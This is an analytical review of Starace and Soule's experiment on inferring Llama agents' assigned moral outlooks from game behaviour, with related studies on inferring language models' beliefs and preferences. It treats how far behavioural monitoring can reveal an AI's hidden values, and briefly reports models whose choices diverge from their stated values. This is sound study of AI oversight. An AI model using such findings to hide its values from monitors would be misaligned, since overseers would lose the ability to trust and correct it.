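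They connect this to a distinction in moral philosophy between duties not to harm people and duties to benefit them. A person breaks a duty not to betray by doing one specific thing, but there are countless ways to benefit someone. This doesn't quite explain the result, because if Good agents each helped in their own way, the variety could make them easier to tell apart. Helping is uninformative only if agents with different outlooks give the same help in the same situation.

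The explanation also works better for some Evil outlooks than for others. The transformer recognised only about 28% of Neutral Evil agents, although they should be as willing to exploit people as any other Evil agents.

The classifier may instead be detecting an effect of Llama's safety training. Meta trained the model to avoid harmful behaviour, which could interfere when it is prompted to play a villain. This training would make Evil agents easier to recognise only if it left a distinctive pattern, such as an odd mixture of cruel and protective choices or unusual wording in the agents' questions. If it only made them behave well, they would be harder to distinguish from Good agents.

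*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) provides independent evidence that language models have trouble playing villains. It tested models on characters from across a moral scale and found that the portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. The biggest difficulty came with the move to selfish characters, and models had most trouble with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training and reports that the problem was disproportionately large in highly safety-trained models. These findings support the idea that safety training distorts the behaviour of Evil characters, but they don't show that the distortion helps a classifier recognise them.

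Starace and Soule reply that they could infer the motivations of Evil agents as well as those of other agents, which would be surprising if safety training had disrupted how the Evil agents played. But the disruption could be limited to moral choices. An agent could hesitate to be cruel and still collect everything of value, because safety training gives it no reason to leave valuables such as a golden idol behind.

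They also argue that any effect of safety training should be the same for all Evil outlooks, whereas accuracy varies widely among them. But the effect in *Too Good to be Bad* was graded, so it could well be stronger for Chaotic Evil characters than for Lawful Evil ones.

Starace and Soule also reply that the 0.7 threshold should have removed games in which safety training overrode the character. They chose the threshold before they knew that Evil agents would be easier to recognise, so they can't have adjusted it to produce that result. But the threshold can remove such games only if out-of-character choices score badly, and the choice in the encounter with the warden scored 0.9 out of 1. There, a Chaotic Evil agent with the Speed motivation reported the warden's abuse to higher authorities because, it said, the sobbing it heard might be urgent. Starace and Soule acknowledge that protective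 choices like this are widespread in their data and probably result from safety training.

So the replies don't rule out the rival explanation, and Starace and Soule don't claim to have done so. Knowing how often each outlook failed the consistency test would help, but the system never saved the failed games to the collection, so they aren't in the raw logs that Starace and Soule deposited in March 2026.

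They suggest repeating the experiment with models that have had less safety training. If the rival explanation is right, Evil agents should be harder to recognise in these models. Researchers would have to train a new classifier on these models' games, because the existing one does much worse on games played by other models.

Both explanations could be partly true. But if much of the effect comes from safety training, the 59.4% for Chaotic Evil reflects how Llama plays villains more than how well behaviour reveals bad values in general.

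### How much information the games contained

Starace and Soule also measure their results in bits. The nine outlooks are about equally common, so an observer starts with log2(9) = 3.17 bits of uncertainty about an agent's outlook. The transformer's guess reduces this by 0.52 bits on average. They describe this as recovering 16.3% of the available information, compared with 97% for motivation, where the classifier's guess removes 1.95 of the 2 bits of uncertainty.

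But 3.17 bits is the entropy of the label, and the games may contain less information than that about the outlook. Nobody has measured how much they contain. It is at most 3.17 bits and, by the data processing inequality, at least the 0.52 bits in the transformer's guesses.

| | Motivation | Moral outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Information in the classifier's guesses | 1.95 bits | 0.52 bits |
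| Possible range for the information in the games | 1.95 to 2.00 bits | 0.52 to 3.17 bits |
| Share of that information the classifier extracted | 97 to 100% | 16 to 100% |

The distinction matters a great deal for the outlook but hardly at all for motivation, where the range is so narrow. If the games contained only slightly more than 0.52 bits about the outlook, the transformer would have extracted nearly everything, and no better classifier could add much. If they contained close to 3.17 bits, a better classifier might name almost every outlook correctly. The figures of 16% for the outlook and 97% for motivation are therefore shares of the information that perfect accuracy would require. The sixfold difference between them doesn't show that the outlook classifier left most of the information in the games unused.

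Fano's inequality doesn't settle this either. After the transformer's guess, 3.17 − 0.52 = 2.65 bits of uncertainty remain. With nine outlooks, log2(K−1) is 3, so the error rate e must satisfy

2.65 ≤ h(e) + 3e.

When e is 0.55, the right-hand side is 2.64, which is just too small. The error rate must therefore be slightly more than 55%, which limits accuracy to about 45%.

This limit applies to someone who sees only the transformer's guess. They might notice, for example, that many agents it labels True Neutral are really Neutral Good, and revise some of its guesses. No rule for revising them could be right more than about 45% of the time. Revision might not even improve on the transformer's own 34%, because it would not help if each label were already the most common true outlook among the agents that receive it. The limit does not apply to an observer who reads the games, since they may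 contain information that the guesses have lost.

Here too, the same accuracy can correspond to different numbers of bits, as in the earlier example with four hidden states. If the transformer were right 34% of the time for every outlook and its errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong answers, its guesses would give only about 0.27 bits of information about the outlook. They give more because some outlooks are easier to recognise and its errors follow a pattern.

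### Overlap that the design allowed

Some of the difficulty came from the game's design. In the table of items above, each item has a different pair of ratings for each motivation, so both items help to distinguish the motivations. For encounters, Starace and Soule allowed closely related outlooks to have identical ratings, because they expected agents with those outlooks to behave alike. If Lawful Good and Neutral Good have the same ratings in an encounter, the same action is best for both, so observing an agent that plays either character faithfully does little to tell them apart.

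The consistency test can't separate them in such an encounter either, because a Lawful Good agent loses no points there for behaving exactly like a Neutral Good one. The contrast between motivation and outlook therefore depends partly on how Starace and Soule wrote the game, not only on a general difference between goals and values.

The effect on the ceiling depends on how often outlooks share ratings and how closely the agents' behaviour follows those ratings. If only Lawful Good and Neutral Good agents behaved identically and every other outlook could be identified with certainty, an ideal observer would be right 89% of the time. If behaviour revealed only whether an agent was Good, neutral or Evil, the observer would be right 33% of the time. But two outlooks with the same ratings in one encounter may have different ratings in the next, and in an average test game the transformer sees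 about 65 steps with an encounter or an item where a difference could appear.

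## What more signal and larger models did to the plateau

Starace and Soule tried two ways of inferring the outlooks more accurately. They changed the game so that behaviour would reveal more, which could raise the maximum possible accuracy. They also tried different networks, which could only bring an observer closer to that maximum.

Most of these networks were *recurrent*, like the LSTM for motivation. According to Starace and Soule, recurrent networks level off at about 24% on the outlooks, ten points below the transformer's 34.0%.

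### Richer games

The project had three phases, and the 34.0% comes from the third.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms in the grid | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Rooms with an encounter that tests outlook | 30% | 30% | 81% |
| Rooms with an item that tests motivation | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Games generated | 19,413 | 6,212 | 17,400 |
| Average steps per game | 7.9 | 21.8 | 90.5 |

A recurrent network identified the outlook 19.2% of the time when 30% of rooms tested it, and 23.0% of the time when 81% did. Starace and Soule then added the question the agent asks before each action to the network's input, and accuracy stayed at 23.0%.

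Accuracy on motivation was 99.7% before the change and 99.9% after, although the share of rooms with items had fallen by three quarters. A few items, or perhaps just the way an agent moves around the grid, must be enough to reveal its motivation.

The 3.8-point gain on the outlooks is uncertain. If each figure came from about 1,500 test games, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. Phase 3 also produced nearly three times as many games as Phase 2, so the network may have had more labelled games to learn from. Another recurrent network had already identified the full profile 24.2% of the time in Phase 2, when only 30% of rooms tested outlook. The full profile includes the outlook, so that network must have identified the outlook at least 24.2% of the time, and the richer games brought no gain over it.

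In their abstract, Starace and Soule credit the gain to the new rooms and the questions together, but in their results the whole gain appears before they added the questions. Some questions are revealing. An agent that asks "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" is probably after wealth, and asking how to free captives suggests a Good outlook. But an agent with almost any Good or neutral outlook might ask how to help someone, and these outlooks were already hard to tell apart.

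The games may also have become longer when the questions were added. The paper's table of settings lists an average of 21.8 decisions per game before the questions and 75.6 with them, although according to the text the new rooms caused this increase. If the table is right, the network did no better even with both the questions and games about three and a half times as long.

A flat score like this has at least two possible explanations. The observer may be failing to use the extra evidence, as it would be if it didn't improve on the types that help 80% and 60% of the time, where a longer record raises the ceiling. Or the extra encounters may not help to tell the types apart, as with the types that both help 70% of the time. This could happen if Lawful Good and Neutral Good agents do the same thing in most of those encounters. Testing a stronger observer on both kinds of game could help to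 show which explanation is right, but Starace and Soule didn't make this comparison with the transformer.

They conclude that the limit on recurrent networks is "architectural rather than data-limited". In the main text of a March 2026 version, they had concluded from the same 3.8 points that the limit was "fundamental". The result fits both conclusions. It also fits a shortage of labelled games, because the new rooms were meant to make each game more revealing, not to provide more games.

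They also tried adding features based on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, such as care and fairness. Features like these can increase usable information, as the product of two acts did for the linear observer. In the March version, though, accuracy stayed between 18% and 20% whether the network received none, two, four or six of these features.

### Larger networks

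Starace and Soule compared six networks on games from Phase 3. The scores are for the full profile, but they are almost the same as the scores for outlook because the networks nearly always got the motivation right.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, separate outputs for outlook and motivation | 1.86 million | 20.4% |
| Recurrent, predicts the profile directly | 1.79 million | 25.0% |
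| Recurrent, predicts in two stages | 2.31 million | 20.6% |
| Recurrent, sorts games into groups first | 5.55 million | 19.8% |
| Recurrent, richer text input | 7.70 million | 19.6% |
| Transformer | 21.4 million | 21.5% |

Starace and Soule's two networks differ in design as well as size, so comparing them can't rule out capacity as the limit. The smaller one, with 1.79 million parameters, chooses among all 36 profiles at once. The larger one, with 5.55 million, first assigns the game to one of five groups of outlooks and then passes it to a specialist for that group. If the first stage were right half the time and the specialist 40% of the time, the network would be right only 20% of the time, however many parameters it had. Starace and Soule argue that capacity can't be the limit because the larger network did worse, but in the March version they attributed its low score to this design,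 since a specialist can't correct the mistake when a game goes to the wrong group.

No two networks in the table differ only in size, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. Even a comparison that isolated it would need careful interpretation, because larger networks sometimes do worse when examples are scarce. The larger networks here might have scored lower because they needed more games.

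Design changes greatly improved accuracy in Phase 2. The first recurrent network identified the full profile 2.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. A better way of combining information from all the steps of a game raised this to 14.8%. Compressing the text input from 512 numbers to 64 raised it to 21.0%, reading the game in both directions raised it to 22.8%, and separating the outputs for outlook and motivation raised it to 24.2%. One run reached 30.3%, but Starace and Soule couldn't reproduce it. Compression would be expected to help if labelled games were scarce, because a network with fewer inputs has fewer accidental patterns to learn.

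Much simpler methods had done about as well in Phase 1. Starace and Soule summarised each game as a set of totals and gave these to two standard classifiers. *Naive Bayes*, which treats each feature as independent evidence, identified the outlook 24.4% of the time. *XGBoost*, which combines many small decision trees, did so 24.7% of the time. Both classifiers identified the motivation only about half the time.

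Two methods that ignored the order of events did as well on games of about eight steps as recurrent networks did on games several times as long. This suggests that the recurrent networks were failing to use some of the evidence, unless each of the later encounters revealed much less. But the simple methods had the advantage of more games, since Phase 1 produced more than either later phase.

Starace and Soule attribute the transformer's lead over these methods to its ability to model sequences. But the transformer also had longer games, more encounters and the full text, any of which could explain the lead.

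### Tuning the transformer

The transformer scored 21.5% in the comparison of six networks, lower than the best recurrent network. Its score rose to 34.0% after Starace and Soule moved to the dataset of 10,338 games and searched for better settings. They first varied one setting at a time, with a single run each.

| Change from the starting settings | Accuracy on outlook |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
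| Half the width | 31.3% |
| Four layers instead of six | 27.3% |
| Smaller training steps | 31.2% |
| Larger training steps | 11.0% |
| More games per training step | 31.6% |
| Less dropout | 27.7% |
| More dropout | 30.2% |

Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each step of a game. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on accidental patterns. The 11.0% for larger training steps is no better than chance, so training can fail completely on these games.

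They then tried every combination of the three most helpful changes (half the width, smaller training steps and more games per step), running each three times. The starting settings averaged 28.4%. Halving the width raised this to 32.4%, and adding smaller training steps raised it to 34.0%. Using all three gave 31.5%.

Starace and Soule chose between these combinations by accuracy on validation games set aside for this purpose. The narrower network scored 32.5% on them both with and without smaller training steps. They broke the tie with a second measure, which gives every outlook equal weight. The scores on it were 0.323 and 0.317. If the tie had gone the other way, they would have reported a plateau of 32.4%.

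The paper's cleanest evidence about capacity comes from varying the network's width, with three runs at each width and all other settings the same. Wider networks did worse, so the 34.0% probably isn't due to a lack of parameters. The winning network was also smaller than the one with 21.4 million parameters in the earlier comparison. Starace and Soule tried nothing narrower, so an even smaller network might do better. The four-layer result points the other way, but it comes from one run and the difference is only two points.

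Tuning accounts for less than half of the rise from 21.5% to 34.0%. With what appear to be the old settings, the transformer already averaged 28.4% on the new dataset, a gain of 6.9 points. Tuning then added another 5.6.

Starace and Soule trained two classifiers on the new dataset, the transformer for outlook and the LSTM for motivation. Recurrent networks might also have predicted outlook better with the new data, but they report no such test. The recurrent networks' outlook scores are identical to those in the March version, so they apparently come from the older data. That version's dataset for recurrent networks averaged 113 games per profile, or about 4,100 in all. If the scores come from that dataset, the transformer's lead of about ten points reflects two and a half times as many games and a systematic search for settings, as well as a different architecture.

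The March version also trained both architectures on the same five-stage schedule. This raised a recurrent network from 19.6% to 26.9% and the transformer from 21.5% to 27.5%. The two ended less than a point apart, and the recurrent network exceeded its supposed limit of 24%.

### What changed between versions

The March version reported 48.9% accuracy for the transformer and credited this to *curriculum learning*, in which a network learns easy distinctions before hard ones. The transformer first learned to separate pairs of opposite outlooks, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil, and got 85 to 92% of these right. It then moved on to groups of four outlooks (78 to 84%), the eight outlooks other than True Neutral (61%), and all nine (52%). The last of the nine stages covered all 36 profiles.

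| | March 2026 version | Reviewed version |
|---|---|---|
| Games used | Separate sets for outlook and motivation | One shared set |
| Accuracy on outlook | 48.9% | 34.0% |
| Information in the guesses about outlook | 0.95 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Accuracy without and with staged training | 21.5% and 48.9% | 29.3% and 28.2% |
| True Neutral agents recognised | 1% | 33.9% |
| Lawful Neutral agents recognised | 66% | 23.2% |
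| Average for Evil outlooks | 68% | 43.0% |
| Average for Good outlooks | 35% | 30.5% |
| Explanation of the transformer's plateau | Behaviour contains too little information | Left open |

Starace and Soule don't attribute the fall from 48.9% to any particular cause, and several things changed in the procedure. The procedure printed in the March version split the games into training and validation sets again at each stage, so a game the network had trained on in one stage could end up in the validation set for a later one. This would tend to inflate the score. The reviewed version splits the games only once. The March version also gives 48.9% as the accuracy on validation games in one table and on test games in another.

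Staged training also gave very different results depending on whether the network's early layers were fixed. In March, Starace and Soule wrote that they kept these layers fixed during later stages so that the network wouldn't forget the easy distinctions. When they tested this on the shared dataset, accuracy was 11.6%, close to chance. Without fixed layers, it was 28.2%, slightly below ordinary training.

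In March, the transformer almost never guessed True Neutral, and Starace and Soule took this as a sign of an "information-theoretic barrier rather than a training artifact". The new transformer recognises a third of True Neutral agents and guesses that outlook too often, so the earlier failure can't have come from a general lack of information about True Neutral in the agents' behaviour. In both versions, Evil outlooks are easier to recognise than Good ones, though the gap has shrunk from 33 points to 12.5.

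If the 48.9% had been a sound measurement on fresh games, the ceiling would have to be about that high, and the new transformer would be well below it. Without an explanation for the fall, we can't use the old figure to estimate the ceiling. Starace's doctoral dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell* (May 2026), still reports a plateau of 49% with nine-stage training and describes the findings as fundamental limits on monitoring behaviour.

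### Which explanations remain

Given the transformer's score on fresh games, the ceiling is probably at least about 34%. The recurrent networks' 24% therefore reflected the limits of those networks, which may have come from too few games or poor settings rather than from their architecture.

Too few labelled games could also explain the transformer's plateau. The dataset has 1.2 million steps, but every step in a game shares the same outlook. The transformer trained on 7,232 games, or about 800 for each outlook. It received an average game as about 65 steps of 4,653 numbers each, and around 300,000 numbers for a single label leaves plenty of room for accidental patterns.

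The benefit of a narrower network fits this explanation. So does the jump from 21.5% to 28.4% before tuning, because the transformer's dataset had grown from about 3,500 games to 10,338. But the selection of games also changed, so the larger dataset may not explain the whole jump. In the March version, the gap between the transformer's training and validation performance also widened in the later stages. Starace and Soule attribute this to the harder task, but difficulty alone would lower both scores. A widening gap usually means that a network is learning accidental features of its training games.

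Starace and Soule don't report a *learning curve*, which would show how accuracy changes with the number of training games. If accuracy was still rising at 7,232 games, it stopped at 34.0% only because there were no more games to train on.

Failed training or an unsuitable design could also explain the plateau. The search covered only a few settings of one type of transformer, and either the learning rate or freezing layers could reduce its accuracy to chance. A different network might detect patterns across encounters that this one misses.

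The remaining possibility is that agents with different outlooks behave too similarly for any observer to do much better. The results don't rule this out, and the identical ratings for related outlooks make some overlap in behaviour likely. Starace and Soule call it an open question whether the 34.0% reflects a limit of this kind of network or "a more fundamental bound on behavioral inference".

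## Whether the hidden belief or value is stable enough to be inferred

Starace and Soule knew which outlook they had assigned to each agent. Researchers who study people can usually check an observer's inferences only against a questionnaire, and people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later.

Suppose a woman's answer to a yes-or-no question about her duties to her neighbours depends on her mood. She gives her usual answer 90% of the time and the other answer 10%. An observer who knows her usual answer but can't tell her mood predicts her answer correctly only 90% of the time, as in the earlier case where one label in ten was wrong.

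### How unreliable labels limit a correlation

For values measured on a scale, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this limit in 1904. It treats a questionnaire score M as the sum of the person's stable value Y and an error E that has nothing to do with Y. The *reliability* of the score is the share of its variance that comes from the stable value:

ρ_M = Var(Y) / Var(M).

If the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large, the reliability equals the correlation between the two sets of scores. Researchers can therefore estimate the reliability by asking everyone twice.

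The observer's estimates, Ŷ, have a reliability of their own, because they would come out a little differently from a new record of the same person. Errors that are unrelated to each other don't change how M and Ŷ vary together, but they increase the spread of both. The correlation that a researcher observes is therefore

r_observed = r·√(ρ_M·ρ_Ŷ),

where r is the correlation between the stable parts. Since r can't exceed 1, the highest observable correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

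Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.64 and the observer's estimates 0.81. The highest observable correlation is then √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. If a researcher finds a correlation of 0.54, dividing it by 0.72 corrects for unreliability and gives 0.75, an estimate of how well the observer tracks people's stable values.

People's agreement with themselves is a useful benchmark, but an observer can exceed it. People's own answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64, while an observer whose estimates were perfectly reliable could reach √0.64 = 0.80, because the second answer contains a new error and the observer's estimate doesn't. Accuracy can exceed self-agreement for the same reason. The woman's two answers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but someone who knows her usual answer would correctly predict the one she gives 90% of the time.

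Repeating the questionnaire helps if the inconsistency is only noise. The average of four rounds would have a reliability of 0.88, which raises the limit for a perfectly reliable observer from 0.80 to 0.94. But if the woman has stopped caring about her neighbours, averaging mixes her old value with her new one. The observer would then need a record of her behaviour from the same period as the label. Two rounds of answers aren't enough to distinguish noise from a real change.

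### Predicting what people will answer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, judged how well a language model could predict people's attitudes by using the consistency of people's own answers as a benchmark. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The figures below come from a later version, in which the researchers repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5.

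An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Park and colleagues gave a language model what a participant had said and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to each question being predicted and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

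Participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Dividing an observer's accuracy by this figure gives its *normalised accuracy*.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on the survey | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
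| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the questions | 75.2% | 95% |

The 92% should be compared with the 75% that an observer who knows nothing about the individual gets by naming the most common answer. In raw accuracy, that observer falls 20.2 points short of the 79.5% rate at which people agree with themselves, and the interview and survey answers together recover 13.5 of those points, or about two thirds. The ceiling may also be above 79.5%. On yes-or-no questions, that rate of agreement is compatible with a ceiling of up to 88%, if people's two answers are independent and their tendencies haven't changed.

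Park and colleagues also applied Spearman's correction. On survey questions with ordered answers, participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76, so even a perfectly reliable observer could reach only about 0.87. The simulation reached 0.64, or 0.74 after correction for unreliability in both the participants and the simulation. Unstable answers therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

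Changes in people's own choices explain much less of the error in the economic games, where players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Participants' choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so predictions could correlate with their choices at about 0.95. Simulations based on interviews or surveys reached 0.45 to 0.50, below the 0.56 reached with demographic details alone. The simulated players' choices were closer than the real players' to those that would earn the most money.

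*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put the idea to a harder test. A *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person after reading that person's previous answers. The twins came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. Peng and colleagues recount that, in an initial test, these twins were 72% accurate on average, which was 88% of the rate at which people's answers matched their own earlier ones. That test didn't compare the twins with a model that knew only the person's demographic details.

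Peng and colleagues made this comparison in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes and 1,784 of the original participants. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, expressed as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic details, 0.734 for one told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' averaged 0.20.

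Unreliable answers can't plausibly explain a correlation as low as 0.20. For that to be the highest correlation possible, people's answers would need a reliability of about 0.04, assuming the twins' answers were perfectly reliable. If the reliability of people's answers were 0.5, correcting for it would raise the correlation to only 0.28. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own. But the results depend on what researchers ask. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, whereas in many of the new studies the questions were about matters far from anything in the twins' data.

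How accurate the inference appears also depends on the score used. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full personal data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' answers distinguished much better between people who felt more and less in control, but were almost as far from people's own answers as before. An observer can also get a low average error by guessing near the middle for everyone, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low error alone isn't evidence that a model has captured an individual.

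### Estimating a language model's belief

A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times and start afresh each time, whereas a person may remember her earlier answers. Smolin and Wilder used this kind of repeated questioning to infer the degree of belief behind a model's answers.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, judged whether a certain player was the werewolf in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

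For each case, they asked the model for 16 separate responses: three estimates of how likely the event was and 13 decisions. In a medical case, for example, one decision was simply whether to screen the patient. Others described the same choice differently. The model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. Someone who maximises expected points should act at the same 20% threshold each time.

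Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the probability of a positive decision rises with z:

log-odds of decision j = α_j + β_j·log(z/(1 − z)), with β_j greater than 0.

α_j and β_j describe how a particular question turns belief into action. Choices alone couldn't fix the scale of z, much as umbrellas couldn't separate Ada's belief from Ben's, so Smolin and Wilder also assume that the probability a model states is equal to z on average. They estimate α_j and β_j from one set of cases. On new cases, they infer z from some of the responses and use it to predict the others.

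This worked well for the most capable models. When the researchers used z, inferred from the probability estimates, to predict the decisions, or the reverse, the predictions usually put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance would give 50%. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted over 90% as well as all the other responses together. Weaker models were less predictable, and their thresholds shifted with the wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

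*Outcome sufficiency* tests whether a decision still carries information about the truth once the observer knows the inferred belief. Suppose the inferred belief is that each patient in a group has a 20% chance of having a disease, and the model recommends screening half of them. If 20% of those it would screen have the disease and so do 20% of the rest, the decision adds no information to the belief. If the figures are 25% and 15%, the model must have used information about the disease that the inferred probability leaves out.

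Smolin and Wilder measure this violation by taking the covariance between the decision and the truth among cases with the same inferred belief, averaging its absolute value, and dividing by how common the outcome is. In the example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025. Kidney disease occurred in 18.2% of the test cases, so the violation is about 14%. Across the three domains, highly capable models had average violations below 5%. For a model that screened half of every group, that would mean the rate of kidney disease differed by less than four percentage points between the patients it screened and the rest.

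The test has two weaknesses as evidence for beliefs. Capable models nearly always make the same decision in cases with the same inferred belief, so their decisions vary little and could add little information beyond that belief. The inferred belief also draws on all 16 responses, including the decision being tested, so it may already contain some of the information that decision would have added. The successful predictions on new cases are stronger evidence.

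A model's belief can change during a conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning and gave five probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. An observer who infers a belief from one conversation can use it to predict the model's answers in another, but usually less accurately than in the first.

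### Whether models have consistent preferences

Evidence about what language models prefer is more mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation. These utilities predicted choices better for larger language models. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models. When questions allowed free-form answers, the largest models chose the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time.

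Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that inconsistent choices are more than noise around one ranking. They asked seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) to compare jokes, the people to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. If a model ranks A above B and B above C, with the same kind of noise for every item, it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain.

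This doesn't quite contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because their method allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose a model has steady opinions of A and B, but its opinion of C varies a lot between replies. It could choose A over B almost every time, B over C 54% of the time and A over C 58% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the model has only one ranking.

Chawla and colleagues also found true cycles, which noise of this kind can't produce. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings can explain this. Suppose a model uses one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B in each reply, with equal probability. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. An observer who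 knew the rankings and their probabilities could still predict only two thirds of its choices, because the ranking can change from one reply to the next.

Such mixtures often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. For the traffic dilemmas, the number of rankings a model used, weighted by how often it used each, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But another model used 4.9 rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Using several rankings may therefore reflect patchy knowledge or some other quirk rather than competing sets of values.

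Newer models seem steadier in at least one respect. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They looked for the sure amount at which a model is indifferent, and repeated each choice 50 times. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.034 tokens or less. For Claude Opus 5, it was 0.312, and the estimate moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the choices together or separately. (The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the more stable model, but on its own measure a larger figure means less stability.)

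Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. This makes them easy to predict but hard to tell apart. If every agent is indifferent at ten tokens, the variance of Y is zero, and an observer can't use the answers to distinguish the agents' attitudes to risk.

Consistent answers also don't necessarily measure the right thing. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen3-32B ranked values the same way in every run, a correlation of 1.0, while the correlation between GPT-5.1's runs was only 0.47. The paper found that a model's rankings could be highly repeatable without being structured like people's values.

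### What models say they value and what they choose

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 24 language models, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model's stated ranking came from asking it to compare the values in pairs, and its revealed ranking came from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

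The agreement between the stated and revealed rankings depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value in every comparison, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "it depends", and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing a model to choose between values it doesn't rank adds arbitrary answers to its stated ranking. This makes the ranking less reliable, and Spearman's formula shows why less reliable measures correlate less. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

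A low correlation between stated and revealed values may mean that a model acts against its stated values, or that it has no stable ranking of values. Decisions may be better labels for a model's values than self-descriptions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that changes in wording moderately affected the values models reported but hardly affected their decisions in tasks about values.

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may not affect an agent's other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first inferred models' rankings of outcomes, then told the models that their work would lead to an outcome they ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome a model had been told about found the work no better when the model preferred the outcome, although other cues in the prompt did change the work's quality. An observer could not infer the ranking from the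 work alone, however stable the ranking was.

### Roles from a prompt and values from training

A model can act on a role that a prompt gives it or on tendencies it acquired in training. The 36-profile experiment measures how well a classifier identifies roles. Mazeika, Chawla, Mikaelson, Smolin and their colleagues mostly studied models without an assigned role, so their results are about tendencies from training, as far as anyone can separate these from the effect of the question.

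A model's stated ranking and its choices can conflict. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its prompt and gave it the dilemmas again. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for models in the Claude family it moved them further away. If a prompt can't reliably make a model follow even its own ranking, a prompt that names a moral outlook may not control its choices well either.

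The labels in the 36-profile experiment have no retest error because they record exactly which outlook Llama was assigned, but Llama may not have expressed each outlook consistently. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, was particularly inconsistent on tests of sexism, racism and morality. In one check, only 28% of its answers on a racism scale were consistent.

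Suppose an agent's behaviour fully revealed its outlook in a share f of its games and revealed nothing about it in the rest. The best possible accuracy would be f + (1 − f)/9, which equals 34% when f is about 26%. The true share is probably higher, since the consistency threshold removed some games in which the agent ignored its role, but unsteady play and the overlap between outlooks could still together lower the best possible accuracy.

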